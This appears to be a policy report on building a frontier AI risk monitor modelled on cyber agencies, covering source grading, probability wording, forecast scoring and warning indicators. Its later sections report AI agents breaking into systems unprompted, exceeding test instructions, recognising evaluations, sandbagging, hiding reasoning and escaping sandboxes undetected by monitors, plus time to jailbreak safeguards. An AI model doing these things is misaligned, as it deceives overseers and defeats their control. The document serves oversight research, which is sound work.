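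A victim's logs are strong evidence of what happened on its own servers but weak evidence of who did it. Hugging Face could count thousands of events without knowing whose model had caused them. A competent security team would get a B for reliability, and its logs a 2 for credibility, since an intruder with administrator rights can delete or alter entries. If a cloud provider's records match the logs, their rating rises to 1.

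The monitor should probably keep its letter grades for sources private. Publishing a C could move a company's share price, and the argument over the grade would draw attention away from the incident. The monitor can still say publicly who supplied which information.

### Three reports with one origin

The code's top mark for information, "confirmed by other sources", is the easiest to give by mistake. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American analysts thought several sources had confirmed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. Most of the detail came from one defector, code-named Curveball, whose story was false. US military intelligence had already identified one of the other sources as a fabricator.

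Counting repeated reports as independent evidence can make an analyst overconfident. Suppose a claim starts at 50%, and a report of it is four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. One report raises the claim to 80%. Three independent reports raise it to about 98%, because the odds multiply to 64 to 1. If the second and third only repeat the first, the claim stays at 80%. An analyst who treated all three as independent would write "almost certain" when the evidence supports the bottom of "highly likely".

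Frontier AI is prone to this because few parties have first-hand evidence. After the September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, a reader could find the conclusions about its research ability in Anthropic's system card, in a summary on METR's website and in any press article that cited both. But METR (2026) explains that it relied primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, as well as background from its own earlier research. It also ran a few tests itself over ten business days, using access that Anthropic provided. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* cites METR's findings as consistent with the company's own rating.

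METR disclosed all of this, and nothing suggests that either party hid anything. But the benchmark scores should stay at 2 because they all come from one source, however many documents repeat them. Only METR's own test results count as partly separate evidence.

Readers can also mistake a report for confirmation of a claim it did not assess. METR (2026) states in its summary for another model, Claude Opus 5.5, that its work was not meant to verify compliance with Anthropic's thresholds and did not assess the model's alignment, so it would be a mistake to cite that summary in support of a "low" misalignment rating.

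Evaluators who depend on a company for information can still judge its reasoning independently. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, written with access to some non-public material, concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its February 2026 claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Such a reviewer can't easily find information that the company itself lacks. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse. A reviewer working from the company's own description of its safeguards would probably have missed the gap too.

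A monitor can test for false corroboration by asking, for every supporting document, who made the original record, whether the reporter could choose which records to look at, and whether the company involved could edit the text. Reports that trace back to the same record count as one source.

By this test, the central fact of the Hugging Face breach is well confirmed. The victim's logs and the stolen credentials in OpenAI's files are separate records, made by organisations that didn't know of each other's evidence at the time. The METR and Redwood analysis adds an independent reading of OpenAI's records, but not a third record.

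A strict test will leave most claims about internal testing at 2 or below. These ratings may frustrate candid developers, but they describe the evidence correctly and give developers a reason to let outsiders select the records.

### Wording for a monitor

A monitor could use the British terms, print the range every time and keep confidence in its own sentence. This example uses invented facts:

> Developer A's session records and the hospital's server logs both show that an agent entered the booking system. The two organisations made these records separately. An agent run by Developer A is likely (55–75%, best estimate 65%) to enter another outside system before 31 March 2027. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on one incident and the developer chose which of its other tests we could examine. Access to all test records since June would raise our confidence.

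Nobody can check a forecast without a deadline. The best estimate lets analysts build one judgement on another without the range widening at each step. If the confidence label proves as inconsistent as it has been in Washington, the monitor could drop it and lose little, since readers get most of the useful information from the reasons.

When investigators offer reassurance, they should state what they searched and what they did not, for example: "We found no unauthorised access in a random sample of 10,000 test runs. We did not examine customers' use." This is a much weaker claim than "there was no unauthorised access", but it is usually as much as the evidence supports.

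The yardstick is too coarse at the low end for catastrophic risks. "Remote chance" covers everything up to about 5%, so it would describe both a 4% chance of mass casualties and a 1 in 100,000 chance, although the first is 4,000 times as large. A monitor should state catastrophic risks in orders of magnitude, for example "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 over the next year". Such ranges will often be wide and the confidence low, but they would still give a government more to plan with than "low".

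## Writing regular assessments and checking them against events

A carefully worded judgement can still be wrong, and analysts find out only if someone checks it against later events. Cyber agencies have a settled routine for producing assessments, but they seldom publish checks of whether past ones proved right. Outsiders can do some of this checking because the old assessments are still online.

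### From question to publication

An assessment starts with a question from someone who has a decision to make. Suppose a health minister asks how AI will change the cyber threat to hospitals over the next two years. The analysts narrow the question by deciding which attackers and uses of AI to cover. They collect what the agency already holds, ask industry and foreign partners for more, and grade the evidence. One of them then writes a draft.

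A colleague who didn't write the draft then argues the opposite case, looks for assumptions that would overturn the conclusion if they were wrong, and asks what evidence is missing. For a US National Intelligence Estimate, representatives of the intelligence agencies go through the text together, and an agency that still disagrees can record its dissent. The analysts then summarise the assessment in key judgements, about a page of conclusions with probability terms, which is all that many ministers read.

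Before publishing an assessment, officials remove anything that would expose a source, and they can lose caveats at the same stage. In October 2002 the US government published a paper on Iraq's weapons drawn from a classified estimate. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the paper left out many of the estimate's caveats, so readers got a more certain picture than officials had.

The NCSC's probability terms have lost less of their meaning when repeated in public. When the British government declassified an assessment in May 2025, the minister Pat McFadden told the public that AI "is going to" make attacks more frequent and intense, but the analysts had written "almost certainly". Tech Monitor, which quoted McFadden, also wrote that AI tools would "likely" help attackers exploit known flaws. The NCSC had again written "almost certainly", so the lowest probability a reader could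 infer fell from 95% to 55%. *Cyber chief*, an NCSC press release from November 2026, described the UK in its headline as "facing" AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The underlying judgement was "highly likely", which leaves a 10–20% chance that no such attack happens.

A frontier AI monitor could follow the same steps, treating developers' trade secrets as agencies treat classified sources. A developer could ask the monitor to remove details of the developer's safeguards, but should have no say over the probabilities. The monitor's assessments would need a wider scope than the NCSC's of 2024 and 2025, which covered how attackers would use AI. No attacker was directing the agents that entered Hugging Face, so that breach was outside the scope of both assessments.

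### Looking forward and looking back

Other agencies' regular reports mostly describe the past year. The BSI's *The State of IT Security in Germany* covers the twelve months to the end of June and comes out in the autumn. It describes the threats, the weaknesses that expose organisations to them, the damage done and how well prepared the country is, and much of it consists of counts.

ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, also publishes its *Threat Landscape* every year. Its method, set out in a separate document in 2022, follows the usual steps of threat intelligence work: agree on what readers need, collect, process, analyse, publish and ask for feedback. The 2025 edition analysed 4,875 incidents from the year to the end of June. About 77% were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic, and activists carried out most of these. Only about 2% of the activists' attacks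 disrupted a service.

Those figures show why a published method is useful. Activists announce their attacks, while spies and many victims keep quiet, so a collection that relies heavily on public reports will overrepresent harmless attacks that were publicly announced. Readers who know how ENISA collects incidents can allow for that. An AI risk monitor that relied on press coverage should also explain to readers how it collects incidents.

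| | NCSC assessments of AI | BSI situation report | ENISA *Threat Landscape* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | About the next two years | The past year | The past year |
| Timing | Irregular, with gaps of 15 and 18 months | Every year | Every year |
| Main content | Judgements with probability terms | Counts and descriptions | Patterns in collected incidents |
| Method | Names the kinds of source and the yardstick | Explains its indicators | Sets out each step in a separate document |
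| How outsiders can check it | Compare judgements with later events | Compare counts with other data | Follow the steps and compare the sources |

An AI monitor would need both forecasts and counts of past attacks. Governments need forecasts to know what to prepare for, but a forecast that attacks will "increase" means little unless someone has already counted them.

### Three assessments of AI and cyber attack

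NCSC published the first of the British assessments, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, on 24 January 2024. It published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* on 7 May 2025, and the assessment covering the period to 2028 with its annual review on 3 November 2026. The last column of the table draws on a chapter of that review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), on Martin, and on O'Sullivan's *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). The judgement about old technology comes from Horne's June speech, as reported by RUSI.

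| Subject | January 2024 | May 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall effect | *Almost certainly* more attacks, with more impact | *Almost certainly* more frequent and intense threats | *Highly likely* to raise attackers' speed, scale and efficiency |
| Who benefits | Sophisticated uses *highly likely* restricted to attackers with data, expertise and money | AI tools *highly likely* to reach a wider range of attackers | Russia, China and other states *highly likely* to use AI routinely by 2028 |
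| Finding and exploiting flaws | *Likely* to make existing techniques more efficient | *Almost certainly* better at exploiting known flaws by 2027 | *Likely* to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028 |
| Fully automated attacks | Flaw-finding and malware still depend on human experts | *Unlikely* to 2027, if the attack is advanced | Attackers will mainly speed up existing techniques |
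| Critical infrastructure | No separate judgement | *Realistic possibility* that critical systems become more vulnerable | Ransomware attack with AI-powered malware *highly likely* by 2028 |

The NCSC's main concern moved from convincing phishing emails in 2024 to software flaws in 2025, and then to attacks on essential services. The other clear trend is the growing group of attackers who benefit.

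Read literally, the first row shows the NCSC becoming less sure that AI would help attackers as the evidence for it grew. This is probably not a real change of mind, because the terms describe slightly different things and the chapter is for general readers. But an agency that changes a term between editions should explain why, so that readers don't have to guess, and one that keeps the term should confirm that it considered the question again.

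The third assessment also names a potential attacker. Horne said China "highly likely" had the intent to use AI against British infrastructure and was best placed to do so, according to *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

### Did the 2024 judgements hold?

The most testable judgement in the 2024 assessment was that sophisticated uses of AI were highly likely to remain limited to attackers with good training data, expertise and money. The assessment covered the two years to January 2026.

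The skilled espionage group GTG-1002, which Anthropic exposed in November 2025, fits the judgement, but two cases Anthropic described in August 2025 fit less well. One criminal used Anthropic's coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Another sold working ransomware despite seeming unable to write it without AI.

Two cases from the GAO assessment of November 2026 are weaker evidence than they look. The low-skilled attacker of February 2026 used stolen passwords to get into devices that had no second login check. The attack was broad but simple, and it supports another judgement from 2024, that AI would lower the barrier for novices. The second case, from June 2026, was sophisticated, with an attacker building a laboratory in which several AI agents looked for new techniques in security research, tested them against security products and reported the results.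 GAO's summary does not indicate how well resourced that attacker was. Both cases also came after the two years had ended, the first by only a few weeks.

The judgement held fairly well for about as long as the NCSC had said it would, with the criminals of August 2025 as the main exception. The reasoning behind it held up less well, because the analysts thought attackers would need good data to train their own models, which would keep out those without it. GTG-1002 and the criminals instead used a commercial model that anyone could rent. Scoring the forecast would miss this error, though noticing it would have warned the NCSC that the barrier could fall quickly.

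The 2024 text is also inconsistent. In one paragraph, it says any gain in writing malware is highly likely to be restricted to attackers who are already capable. But its table of gains by type of attacker lists a "moderate uplift" in tools for novices, from a low base, and only a "minimal" one for established criminal groups. The case of the August 2025 ransomware seller would support the table over the paragraph.

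### Did the 2025 judgement fail?

In May 2025 the NCSC thought it unlikely that anyone would develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "to 2027", and wrote that skilled attackers would have to stay involved. On the yardstick, "unlikely" means a 25–35% probability.

Fourteen months later, agents broke into Hugging Face with no human directing them. Then AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models broke into a well-secured simulated network without human help in every run that finished.

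The NCSC's judgement seems to have failed, with more than a year of its period possibly still to run. It was about whether such attacks could be developed, and by late 2026 that had largely happened. In its defence, the NCSC could point out that no criminal or spy had built the agents that entered Hugging Face, that AISI's simulated network had no security team trying to stop the models, and that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The word "advanced" is also open to argument.

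That alone doesn't make it a bad forecast, because some unlikely things should happen. The analysts had also warned that "technical surprise" was likely.

According to O'Sullivan, the NCSC expects in its 2026 assessment that attackers will mainly speed up existing techniques instead of handing whole attacks to autonomous systems. This is a forecast of what attackers will choose to do, whereas the 2025 assessment was partly about what was possible. The newer forecast is easier to justify, since attackers may have good reasons to stay in control, but much harder for outsiders to check.

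### Judgements that nobody can score

Some judgements are so safe or vague that no event could prove them wrong. Five of the six key judgements of 2025 contain the words "almost certainly". One is that insufficient cyber security will almost certainly give attackers more opportunity to misuse AI, which is true by definition. Another is that keeping pace with frontier AI will almost certainly be critical to cyber resilience for the decade to come, which nobody can check before 2035.

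Other judgements lack a measure. The 2024 table ranks gains as "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift" without explaining how to tell them apart. The NCSC judged in 2025 that critical systems might become "more vulnerable" if defences lag or stay the same, but it gives no test for the condition or the result. According to Martin, the agency also believes that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" as AI spreads, but that this advantage "is not a given", a view that no outcome could prove wrong.

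Deadlines are also imprecise. The 2024 document refers to the next two years, the next eighteen months and the period "to 2025". A forecast "by 2028" could expire at the start or the end of 2028.

The 2024 assessment proposes one check on its main forecast. A rise in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had harnessed AI. This sign is unreliable because attacks can rise or fall for other reasons. Nationally significant incidents fell sharply in the year to August 2026, but few analysts would conclude from this that attackers had stopped using AI.

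The judgement about ransomware on critical infrastructure comes closest to something useful, and a small rewrite would fix it:

> It is highly likely (80–90%, best estimate 85%) that, before 1 January 2029, ransomware will disrupt a critical infrastructure operator in the UK, and that the NCSC will confirm that the malware used an AI model while running.

The rewritten forecast has to specify whether it means malware that an AI wrote or malware that queries an AI during the attack. AI-written malware is probably already too common to make a good forecast.

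A judgement from December 2026 is even easier to check. The NCSC thinks open-weight models will likely match the latest hacking ability during 2027, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. AISI could test this by running open-weight models on the same simulated network before the end of 2027. The forecast may be too cautious, since open-weight models have recently trailed the best ones by four to six months, which points to the first half of 2027. But AISI has cautioned that the gap it measured does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps.

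### Putting numbers on the record

The usual way to score a forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The scorer counts an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, subtracts that from the forecast probability, and squares the difference. Lower scores are better. A judgement at 97% that comes true scores (0.97 − 1)² = 0.0009. A judgement at 85% that fails scores 0.85², or about 0.72, which is roughly 800 times as high. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

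The table scores four NCSC judgements using a number within each term's range. The lenient reading resolves doubtful cases in the agency's favour, and the strict reading against it.

| Judgement | Probability | Lenient reading | Cost | Strict reading | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: attackers will go on using AI for phishing, reconnaissance and coding | 97% | True | 0.0009 | True | 0.0009 |
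| 2024: attackers will achieve more advanced uses before 2025 | 30% | False | 0.09 | False | 0.09 |
| 2024: sophisticated uses will stay with well-resourced attackers | 85% | True | 0.0225 | False | 0.7225 |
| 2025: someone will develop fully automated advanced attacks | 30% | False so far | 0.09 | True | 0.49 |
| Average | | | 0.05 | | 0.33 |

The NCSC scores as either an excellent forecaster or a worse one than someone who always answers 50%, depending only on how a reader resolves two sentences. When an agency publishes a judgement, it therefore has to state what would settle that judgement and name someone outside the drafting team to settle it.

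Even with clear judgements, an agency would need a long time to build enough of a track record to show its accuracy. If it made ten forecasts at "highly likely" and eight came true, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate at that level would be about 49% to 94%. With 34 successes out of 40, the interval would narrow to 71–93%. The outcomes are also correlated. If AI progresses faster than the analysts assumed, many of their judgements will fail together, so 40 forecasts about AI provide less evidence of accuracy than 40 forecasts about unrelated subjects.

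Agencies could also improve their average by filling a report with safe predictions. One failed prediction made at 85% has a penalty of 0.72, but adding nine correct predictions made at 97% would bring the average down to 0.07. Comparing the agency's forecasts with a simple method on the same questions, such as predicting that the current trend will continue, would be fairer.

A warning can prevent the attack it forecasts, which makes the forecast look wrong. If the NCSC warns hospitals about a flaw and they fix it, the attack may never come. Analysts can handle this by giving two probabilities, one if the hospitals act and one if they don't, and scoring only the one that applies. To do this, they need a test for whether the hospitals acted. The 2025 judgement on critical systems had no test of this kind.

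An agency's record is still worth publishing, because even a mediocre score would give ministers a better idea of how much weight to put on "highly likely" than no score at all.

### How quickly a forecast ages

Agencies can report on ransomware gangs once a year because the gangs' methods usually change gradually. AI models change faster. In November 2026, METR estimated that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. At that doubling rate, horizons would grow about tenfold between two annual reports and about a hundredfold over a two-year forecast, for example from one day of work to a hundred.

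Estimates of the rate of progress can change within months. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the hacking abilities of frontier models were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the doubling time to 4.7 months. New models from Anthropic and OpenAI then exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. METR and AISI measure different tasks, so their figures are not interchangeable, but together they show how much a forecast depends on the assumed rate.

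| Time between reports | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | 2.8 times | 5.9 times | 10 times |
| 2 years | 8 times | 34 times | about 100 times |

A two-year forecast made in November 2025 using the estimated eight-month doubling time would have given an eightfold rise. The same method three months later would have given a 34-fold rise.

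A longer time horizon doesn't mean a proportional rise in danger. An attacker who already has enough ability gains little from more, and defenders get better models too. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that the timeline was "not years, it is months", but in early November officials were still pointing out that the surge in newly found flaws had not brought a matching rise in exploitation. The table is a guide to how fast the models under assessment change, but it doesn't directly indicate how many people they will harm.

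Publication delays also matter. The BSI's 2025 report came out in November and covered events up to the end of June. At the rate METR estimates, AI time horizons would have more than doubled in between.

### An annual report with updates

The bodies that assess frontier AI have already moved away from a purely annual schedule. The first *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Two shorter updates came out in October and November 2025 because the field was moving too fast for a yearly publication. A report with so many contributors can't come out every quarter, but a few of them can revise one chapter between editions.

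AISI publishes test results when it has them and collects the trends in a longer report, which soon goes out of date. In December 2025, AISI reported that models had begun to complete expert-level hacking tasks that year. Twelve months later, models could take over a hardened network from start to finish.

Four weeks after the annual review, on the day AISI published its results, the NCSC posted its latest update, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies, the agency told organisations that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was now likely to be out of date. By that standard, the NCSC's own May 2025 assessment, which was supposed to last until 2027, is also likely to be out of date.

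The timing shows the limits of reacting to events. AISI tested the newer model between 10 and 13 November, but the public didn't learn the result until 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the simulated network to hold out for much longer. The network took five months to build, longer than one of METR's doubling periods.

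Haste also affected the wording. The NCSC wrote that it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into a proportion of British company networks. "Possible" isn't a term on the yardstick, and "a proportion" is too vague to help someone plan a budget. Updates get less challenge than full assessments, so their writers need the standard terms more.

If an agency publishes only when something happens, readers can't tell whether its silence means that nothing has changed or that nobody has looked. A short quarterly note would solve this by listing each judgement that is still open with its current and previous probabilities, even if they are the same. At METR's rate, models would improve by a factor of about 1.8 between notes, which analysts can keep up with.

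A monitor's calendar could then look like this:

- once a year, a full report with counts, new judgements and the scores of those that have expired
- every three months, a two-page list of open judgements and any changes
- within a week of certain events, an update that names the judgement it changes and gives the new probability

The monitor should announce in advance which events trigger an update. Otherwise officials can delay an awkward update until after a summit or a product launch. Good triggers are a control incident with a high grade, a model passing the hardest test available, and an event that clearly contradicts a published judgement.

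Most of the scored judgements should cover six or twelve months, with only a few looking two years ahead. Analysts can check shorter forecasts sooner, so they learn faster. Ten new judgements a quarter would produce about 40 results in the first eighteen months or so, more than the NCSC's three assessments could produce in almost three years. Two-year judgements are still worth making, because a hospital needs that long to replace its equipment, but their ranges should be much wider than the range any single term on the yardstick covers.

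A quarterly cycle would take a small team a lot of time. The team could save some time by reusing the same questions in each note, which would also make changes easier to see. If staff are short, it should make fewer judgements, say five instead of ten, so that an outsider can try to refute each one.

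## Monitoring risks that have not yet caused an incident

Analysts can score forecasts about ransomware because attacks are frequent. Incident reporting also depends on frequent events, since agencies study many moderate incidents to learn how serious ones begin. The gravest AI risks, such as an engineered epidemic or an agent that its developer can no longer shut down, may offer few or no earlier events to learn from. This is the greatest limit on what a frontier AI monitor can borrow from cyber agencies.

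The absence of past incidents is weak evidence that a risk is low. If a catastrophe has the same unknown chance of happening every year, and three years have passed without one, the yearly chance could still be as high as 63% (the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval). After ten years without one, the limit is still about 26%. Only other evidence could justify a much lower estimate.

Moderate events can also mislead if their causes differ from those of severe ones. Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the company had taken declining injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe. But injuries such as falls and cuts have different causes from explosions. Similarly, counting chatbots' offensive answers would do little to show whether an agent might resist being shut down. The break-ins of summer 2026 are more useful because those agents got past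 limits that an agent would also have to get past to escape permanently.

### How warning analysts handle rare events

Military intelligence has worked on this problem for decades. Cold War analysts had never seen a Soviet attack on Western Europe, so they listed what the Soviet army would have to do before launching one, such as calling up reservists, moving bridging equipment forward and stocking field hospitals. An observable sign chosen in advance to show that a risk is growing is called an indicator. Analysts checked their lists of indicators regularly, even when nothing seemed to be happening.

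An indicator needs a threshold at which it counts as a warning, and a named person who has to act when the indicator reaches it. Without them, people tend to explain away each sign as it appears. In autumn 1973 Israeli intelligence saw Egyptian and Syrian forces gathering at the borders, but its chiefs believed that Egypt would not attack before it had better aircraft and missiles. They had also watched Israel mobilise that spring for a war that didn't come. On 5 October, the day before the attack, the head of military intelligence still considered war improbable.

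Cyber agencies occasionally warn of threats before they cause disruption. In February 2024, CISA, the NSA and the FBI announced that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had been inside some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. The group had not yet disrupted anything, but the networks held little worth spying on, so the agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt them in a future crisis. They also described the traces that operators should look for.

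For AI risks whose effects would be widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends setting capability thresholds before a model's release and keeping the means to take over, restrict, roll back or shut down the system. The survey also found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, so most governments would have little to build a warning system on.

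In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes giving developers 24 hours to report any event that weakened their safety claims. A government agency could then coordinate containment and require all relevant developers to fix the same weakness. But the proposal covers only publicly released models, and most of the known break-ins of 2026 happened before the models involved were released.

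### Indicators for two risks

The tables below show what a small warning list might look like. The thresholds are examples, and a real monitor would have to agree on actual thresholds with developers and outside experts.

The misuse risk is that criminals with little skill use AI to shut down hospitals or water supplies.

| Indicator and source | Threshold | Who acts, and how | Likely false alarm |
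|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models' results on AISI's hardest simulated network | A model takes over the network in half its runs | The head of the NCSC warns operators of essential services the same day | The network has no security team, so success there may not carry over |
| Time AISI's testers need to get round the safeguards of a model that is good at hacking | Under two hours | The developer's head of safeguards limits the model to vetted users | Testers reuse a method they already know |
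| Developers' records of banned accounts | Three unskilled users in one quarter carry an attack through to damage | The head of the national cyber agency asks every developer to search for similar accounts | Students or hired security testers resemble criminals |

The loss-of-control risk is that an agent keeps running on computers its developer doesn't control.

| Indicator and source | Threshold | Who acts, and how | Likely false alarm |
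|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests of whether a monitor notices attempts to leave a sandbox | More than a quarter of attempts succeed without an alert | The developer's security chief requires human review of that model's runs with internet access | The simulated sandbox is weaker than the real one |
| Simulated break-ins that an authority plants among a developer's test runs | The developer's tools miss more than one in ten | The same official stops unattended runs until the tools improve | The planted cases look unlike real ones |
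| Models deliberately underperforming or copying themselves without any prompt, according to AISI or outside evaluators | One confirmed case | The head of AISI tells ministers and other developers within 24 hours | A software fault makes a capable model score badly |

Most of these indicators need a baseline, and some baselines exist. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement from December 2025, reported that AISI needed several hours to find a general way round a model's safety rules, up from minutes for the previous generation. For GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it needed six hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI then changed the safeguards, and AISI could not properly test the final version. An indicator based on an earlier version could miss that the safeguards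 had become stronger or weaker, so the tester needs access to the version that users get.

The baseline for underperformance is older. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a January summary by the law firm CMS, reports that AISI had found models could deliberately do badly when told to, but had no evidence that any did so, or copied themselves, spontaneously. Several generations of models have come out since.

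In AISI's December results, at least two models have already crossed the threshold for leaving a sandbox without an alert.

### False alarms and disputed thresholds

Warnings of rare events are mostly false alarms, even with good indicators. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening in any year, and an indicator crosses its threshold in 90% of the years before a catastrophe and in 10% of all other years. Over 1,000 years, it would give nine correct warnings and 99 false ones, so a warning would be right about 8% of the time. If two independent indicators of the same quality both crossed their thresholds, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 45%.

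AI indicators are rarely independent, because one new model can move several of them in the same week. A monitor should therefore take a modest, reversible step, such as adding human review, when one indicator crosses its threshold, and reserve drastic steps for when several cross theirs based on separate evidence.

In August AISI reported that its own agents had gone beyond their instructions during a hacking test and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designed the tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume. The pause was the right decision, but during it Britain went without some of the measurements that a warning list would depend on. A monitor therefore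 needs a second source for each important indicator.

Developers and evaluators may also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic stated that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2", the company's threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and conceded that it might plausibly be above the threshold. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

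A threshold of exactly two is of little use if the measurement can't distinguish 1.9 from 2.1 and the company decides which value to believe. The rule should specify in advance how to handle this uncertainty. For example, it could treat a threshold as crossed once an outside evaluator can't rule that out. This would cause more false alarms, which is acceptable for an early warning if the first response requires few resources.

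### Six sources of evidence about AI-enabled attacks

The misuse indicators depend on whether someone can see what attackers do. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an undated newsletter post, lists six sources of evidence and argues that several are fragile. The main danger is that attackers switch from models hosted by developers to open-weight models run on their own machines. The last column of the table shows what would remain of each source in that case.

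| Source | Who holds the evidence | If attackers run open-weight models themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | Governments, developers, evaluators | Remains, and anyone can test the models |
| Flaws that AI finds in real software | Security firms, AI companies, defenders | Remains |
| Openly published AI hacking tools | Everyone | Remains, as a minimum estimate of what attackers have |
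| Underground forums | Firms and police who watch them | Remains in part, since attackers would have less need to buy access to jailbroken hosted models |
| Forensic work after attacks | Victims and the firms they hire | Weakens, because no developer's records can confirm the findings |
| Developers' usage data | Developers | Disappears |

Forums, forensics and usage data, which show what attackers actually do, would weaken or disappear as sources. A monitor could still get a reasonable picture of the models' abilities from evaluations, flaw-finding and published tools, but lose track of how criminals and spies use the models.

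Usage data is the most detailed of the six. Anthropic used it to discover the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. Forensic investigators seldom get as much detail. In one exception, the security firm Gambit Security accessed an attacker's private servers and found the files that had set up Anthropic's coding agent for the attack. Many incidents are never investigated deeply enough to show whether AI played a part.

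Forums are a poor substitute because the most capable attackers rarely discuss their work there. One study of forum conversations from the first half of 2025 found that criminals generally doubted that AI was useful for attacks. That finding is probably out of date, but it shows that forums are useful for learning about the opinions and purchases of ordinary criminals.

The post predicts that attackers will move to open-weight models if these become about as cost-effective as hosted ones, if developers' safeguards become too strict, or if most attacks don't need the best models. The NCSC expects open-weight models to match the latest hacking ability during 2027, so a monitor may have about a year to prepare, or less if ordinary attacks don't need that ability.

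Decoy systems, which defenders set up to attract attackers and record what they do, would still work when no developer can observe the model. The post also proposes a public-interest exchange in which developers, cloud platforms and others combine their evidence, since each may see only part of an attack. The exchange would have to start while developers still have evidence to contribute.

### Why a network log is stronger evidence than a test

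If attackers do leave the hosted models, monitoring will depend more on evaluations, which are weaker evidence than the network logs that cyber agencies are used to. A server records a connection whatever the visitor intends, although an intruder with enough access can delete the entry. An evaluation depends on how the model behaves during the test, and a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would elsewhere or do worse on purpose.

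AISI published new measurements of this problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026). In 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

The model was right that it was being tested, and suspecting a test isn't the same as acting on the suspicion. But the difference affects what evaluators can conclude. If they run 1,000 tests and see no bad behaviour, they can normally conclude that the true rate is below about 0.3%. If the model suspects a test 96% of the time and always behaves well when it does, only 40 of those tests provide information, and the rate when it doesn't suspect a test could be as high as 7%. Anthropic's own audits found that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts. If that is the better figure to use, 570 tests would count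 and the limit would be about 0.5%. Evaluators can't tell which figure to use until they know how suspicion affects behaviour.

AISI also measured how well monitors can follow what an agent is doing. A monitor here is usually another AI model that reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. An article on the Chinese news site Ifeng, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures:

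- GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any steps that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed problems worth about six minutes.
- Recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they still struggle to keep this up over very long texts.
- In the weakest of several simulated sandboxes, 45% of the escapes that Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions. The rate for earlier models was below 15%. A newer model that AISI calls DERWENT, whose developer it has not named, reached 32%.

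The last figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. If refusals were spread evenly, about one in six of all runs ended in an unnoticed escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards and told it to escape, so the results show what models can do under instruction, not how often they do it unprompted.

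The trend in monitorability is more worrying than any single figure. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) used 25 expert interviews to forecast how oversight of AI might weaken. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the December figures, found that many of the properties it tracks were weakening, some faster than the team had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Its *Technical primer* (2026) adds that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

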